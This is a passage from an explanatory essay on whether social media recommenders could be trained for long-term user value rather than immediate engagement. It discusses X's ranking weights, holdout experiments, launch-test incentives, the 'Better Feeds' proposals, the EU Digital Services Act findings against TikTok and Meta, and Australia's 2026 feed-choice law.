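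One prediction, of how many seconds a viewer will spend on a post, does cover what happens after the post gets their attention. Each predicted second adds 0.004 points, so 30 seconds adds 0.12, as much as the teaser in the earlier example gained from people opening it. This should help a good long post compete with a teaser that people leave at once, but a teaser that keeps people waiting 30 seconds for nothing would also gain 0.12.

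The formula could still reflect longer-term goals if X chose the weights by studying which reactions come before frequent visits. But a comment in the code explains the size of some weights by how rare the actions are. The code shows what the ranking rewards, but not what experiments X ran, which results led it to change a weight, or what its managers hoped to achieve.

The August code also contains a tool that X could use to measure long-term effects. It assigns each pair of post and viewer to one of 100 groups, effectively at random, and can withhold the post from the viewer when the pair falls in certain groups. Suppose X withheld 1% of pairs, and a fifth of the 2,100 posts that someone sees in a month were teasers. People would miss about four teasers a month on average, but by chance some would miss one and others eight. X could then check whether those who missed more teasers visited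 more often later.

If each teaser reduces visits by 0.01, as in the earlier example, and the standard deviation of monthly visits is 20, about 7.5 million users would be enough to detect the average effect. A large platform could run a test of that size, but it would give one average for all teasers rather than a value for each post and viewer. In X's published settings, the share of withheld posts is zero. X may use a different setting in practice, and Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't confirm that published code is the code that runs.

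### Why outsiders can't easily test a long-term objective

None of these experiments and audits isolates the effect of training a recommender on long-term outcomes. To do that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to two recommenders that differed only in their rewards, one trained on immediate engagement and the other on later visits. Months later, they would need to measure how much clickbait and false content each group saw.

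A browser extension is poorly suited to this because it receives only the first 30 to 50 posts, after the platform's ranking has discarded thousands of others. The discarded posts may include the ones that would bring someone back next month. Researchers could add posts of their own, as Stray and colleagues did, but they would then be testing the added posts as well as the new objective.

The extension would also record the wrong outcome for many people. It would count someone who stopped visiting on a laptop but kept using the phone app as a lost user. A recommender trained on those records might learn to avoid posts merely because people saw them before switching devices.

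The sample would also be too small. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had about 1,400 people for each of its rankings. If half of them visited on a given day, a comparison of two such groups could reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more, by the rule of thumb used earlier. Platforms usually report much smaller retention gains. Averaging over many days would help, but probably not enough to detect gains that small.

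Running X's published ranker on a private computer wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be no real users to come back or stay away. Researchers would have to simulate users, and the result would depend on how they assumed people respond to clickbait.

Outsiders could instead compare a platform's feeds before and after it announced a long-term objective, but companies change many things at once, so outsiders couldn't tell which change had reduced clickbait. When Kuaishou's generative recommender began to show fewer content-farm videos, for example, anyone who saw only the feeds might have credited the new model rather than the penalty the company had added.

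## Would platforms adopt a long-term objective, and what do rules ask of them?

Unlike outsiders, a platform could run an experiment that gives one group of users a recommender trained on later visits and follows them for a year. But companies usually decide what to launch after a week or two, when a recommender that gives up clicks now for visits later looks worst.

### How a good change fails its launch test

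The four levels of objective that Cunningham and colleagues describe help to explain where a company stops pursuing long-term outcomes. In an invented example, a team wants to penalise teasers. The penalty lowers activity by 0.6% at once and eventually adds 1%, with half of that benefit arriving in the first month. Activity is then 0.3% down after two weeks, back to its starting level after nearly six weeks, and 0.3% up after three months.

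| Level | What the company looks at | When | What happens to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goals | Daily users, revenue, share of views that break the rules | Ongoing | Makes no visible difference |
| Team goals | All the team's launched changes, compared with a holdout | After 6–12 months | Never counts, because it never launched |
| Launch test | Changes in clicks, views and quality | After 1–2 weeks | Fails, with activity down 0.3% |
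| Value model | Predicted clicks and quality for each item | Each time someone opens the feed | Weights stay as they were |

The six-to-twelve-month holdout, meant to capture long-term effects, can only reveal mistakes that the team launched. If the team drops the penalty after two weeks, neither group sees it, and nobody learns that it would have helped in the long run. Even a harmful launch can go unnoticed, because the holdout measures all the changes together. If 20 changes raise daily users by 0.5% in total, one that lowers them by 0.2% is hard to find.

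A recommender trained on return visits would have to pass the same launch test. The test would compare it for two weeks with a ranker trained on clicks, and clicks would be one of the measures.

Managers can overrule the test or extend it. YouTube kept demoting tabloid videos long enough for watch time to recover, which took three months. Managers also weigh quality when deciding what to launch, so they may accept a small loss of activity for a large drop in clickbait. Someone still has to decide how large a drop justifies a 0.3% loss. Forecasting long-term results from users' early behaviour could shorten the wait, provided the forecasts include some sign of users' disappointment.

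### Is it in a platform's interest?

Someone who stops visiting sees no more advertisements, so a platform has a commercial reason to care about retention. Cunningham believes that platform leaders would give up a substantial amount of engagement for higher retention.

Platforms' behavior partly supports this. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms put substantial weight on quality signals, which implies they accept less engagement, at least in the short run. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop had also modified their rankings for political and health content. But platforms have other reasons to care about quality, including pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, so these choices don't show that retention alone would have been enough reason to make them.

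The value of retention also depends on how a company earns its money. For a platform that sells advertising,

income = daily users × ads each user sees × price per ad

If removing teasers eventually raised the number of daily users by 0.4% but each user saw 1% fewer ads, an ad-funded platform's income would fall by about 0.6%. It would stay lower unless advertisers paid about 0.6% more per ad to appear beside better content. A subscription service would probably gain from the same change, because extra views bring it no income.

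*Better Feeds*, a report by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, also points to incentives inside and outside the company. Companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. A team that gives up clicks this quarter has to explain the loss before it can show the benefit.

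Competition could make platforms more or less likely to adopt a long-term objective. If people can easily move to a rival, a platform loses more visits by disappointing them, which strengthens the case for such an objective. But a platform that accepts a smaller audience for three months may lose advertisers to its rivals.

A platform's self-interest protects people least when the harm falls on someone other than the reader, such as a child who catches measles because a classmate's parent believed a false story. The desire to retain users gave Facebook and YouTube a reason to keep demoting clickbait even though no law required it, but it gives them much less reason to act against falsehoods that readers enjoy.

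### What "Better Feeds" proposes

*Better Feeds* sets out the consensus of 16 experts, though not all of them agree with every detail. Four of the experts also co-wrote the workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two documents aren't fully independent. The core proposals, designed with US law in mind, would require platforms to do three things.

- **Disclose how they rank.** Platforms would publish the data and weights their recommenders use, the metrics they use for long-term user value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that design recommenders.
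- **Offer better choices.** Users could choose among several recommenders, at least one of which the platform had optimised for long-term value. Minors would get such a recommender by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform knew too little about what served them in the long run.
- **Run long holdouts.** Platforms would continuously keep some users off design changes for 12 months or more, publish the aggregate results, and submit the experiments to an independent audit.

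Publishing the metrics that companies use to judge their teams would most directly address the problem with launch tests. Outsiders could then see if a company that says it values long-term satisfaction judges its ranking team on weekly clicks.

For countries outside the United States, the group goes further, proposing that long-term value be the default for everyone. It would also have platforms measure harm to at-risk groups and publish a representative sample of the public posts people see in a typical session. Researchers could then run a clickbait detector on samples from before and after a platform changed its objective.

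Moehring and colleagues don't want chronological feeds to be the only alternative to engagement ranking, because such feeds reward accounts that post constantly, as spammers do.

### Cost, secrecy and measurement

For the largest platforms, long holdouts should be cheap. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a holdout of about 2 million people, compared with a much larger group of other users, can detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in a return rate of 50%. Suppose a platform has a billion users, and a year of improvements gradually raises its income per user by 5%. Withholding those improvements from 2 million people would cost about 0.005% of its income, plus the expense of keeping the old version running. A platform with 5 million users couldn't detect the same change even if it put half of them in the holdout.

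A more serious objection to publishing weights is that spammers and rivals can read them too. X has shown that a large platform can publish them anyway. But it changed the weight of a like between August and December, so a yearly disclosure would soon be out of date.

Some recommenders don't have a short list of weights to publish. Kuaishou's P-Score comes from a neural network that values the same action differently for different people. Outsiders would need to know which outcomes Kuaishou trained the network to predict, and how it combined them, to learn what the network rewards. A disclosure rule written for a formula like X's might not require platforms to disclose this.

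The hardest problem is deciding what counts as long-term value. A company that chose its own measure might pick daily active users, then report success even if people regret using its feed. An auditor could confirm that the number was accurate but not that it was the right thing to measure.

Holdouts also measure only the effect of recent changes. If a feed was full of clickbait at the start of the year and the company changed nothing, the holdout would show no difference. It would not capture improvements in what creators make either, because users in the holdout see the improved content too.

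In the United States, any such law would probably face a court challenge. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms across 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court. Judges have had to consider both free speech and Section 230, which shields platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

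### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the risks that recommenders create, with the strictest duties for platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Digital duty of care*, a summary of similar plans in Australia by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the central duty as identifying, analysing and assessing systemic risks linked to a platform's services.

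At least once a year, platforms must assess risks such as harm to elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. They must consider how their recommenders contribute and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing the recommender. The Act could therefore cover false vaccine stories that spread widely, but almost certainly not a teaser about a celebrity's dress.

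The Act also requires these platforms to:

- explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others, though not the numerical weights
- offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user
- pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance
- explain to the European Commission, on request, how their recommenders work and how they test them
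- give approved researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks.

Researchers could in principle use that access to request results from long holdouts, which would overcome some of the limits of browser extensions. But the Act doesn't require platforms to run holdouts, so the results may not exist.

The Commission has made three relevant preliminary findings in 2026. In February, it objected to TikTok's "addictive design", including endless scrolling that it said could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the finding "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

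In July, the Commission reached a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram. It listed personalised recommendation algorithms among their addictive features, along with endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

The third finding, in November, concerned TikTok's recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more of them. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the system treats repeated watching and liking as "positive signs of interest". TikTok disputes this finding too.

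This problem is similar to choosing a reward, but a longer horizon might not solve it. Someone who worries about their weight may return every day to watch videos that make the worry worse. If the recommender were rewarded for those visits, it would be trained even more strongly to show the videos.

### Australia's choice of default

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that the law requires annual written risk assessments and lets users opt out of algorithmic feeds. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the government has announced a 12-month transition.

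Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must ask new and existing users to choose a default feed with either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow.

The plan doesn't impose a chronological default, although some coverage described it that way. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts but not how the platform orders them. A platform could therefore still rank friends' posts by predicted clicks unless the detailed rules prevent it. The government was still consulting on those rules in late November.

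Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred the default to be feeds without algorithmic recommendations. The default matters because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, few people use the controls that platforms already offer. However, asking every user may get more of them to choose.

A feed of only followed accounts would remove teasers from strangers, but not from pages the user follows. It would do little about false stories, since most exposure to untrustworthy sources comes from accounts people follow. If the platform also dropped its quality signals, the share of untrustworthy content could rise, as it did with Facebook's chronological feed in 2020.

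Platforms also have a commercial objection. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, writes that Meta and others have repeatedly said that engagement falls with chronological feeds, even though users claim to prefer them. Hutchinson suggests that less scrolling might be good for society, so a fall in engagement wouldn't show that removing algorithmic sorting had failed.

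The broader duty of care may not help much with political misinformation either. UTS (2026) analyzed the September draft and found little to suggest that the duty would in practice cover risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the DSA.

### Could a law set the training horizon?

The DSA doesn't specify which outcome platforms should train on or how far ahead they should measure it, and Australia's feed choice concerns whose posts people see. *Better Feeds* comes closest because it calls for recommenders optimised for long-term value, but it is a proposal and leaves the training method to the platform.

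A rule that set the horizon directly would be easy to get around. Suppose a law required a discount factor of at least 0.99. If a company counted each day as a step, a return visit 30 days later would keep 74% of its weight. If it counted each video as a step, a reward would lose half its weight after 69 videos, which some people watch in about an hour. The company would comply with the law either way, and it could still reward watch time.

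Regulators can instead judge a recommender by its effects, as the Commission is trying to do, but that lets platforms choose the remedy. If the Commission confirms its November finding, TikTok could retrain its system to recognise when repeated watching is a sign of distress. It could also limit how many similar videos appear in a row, which would be quicker and leave the training objective unchanged.
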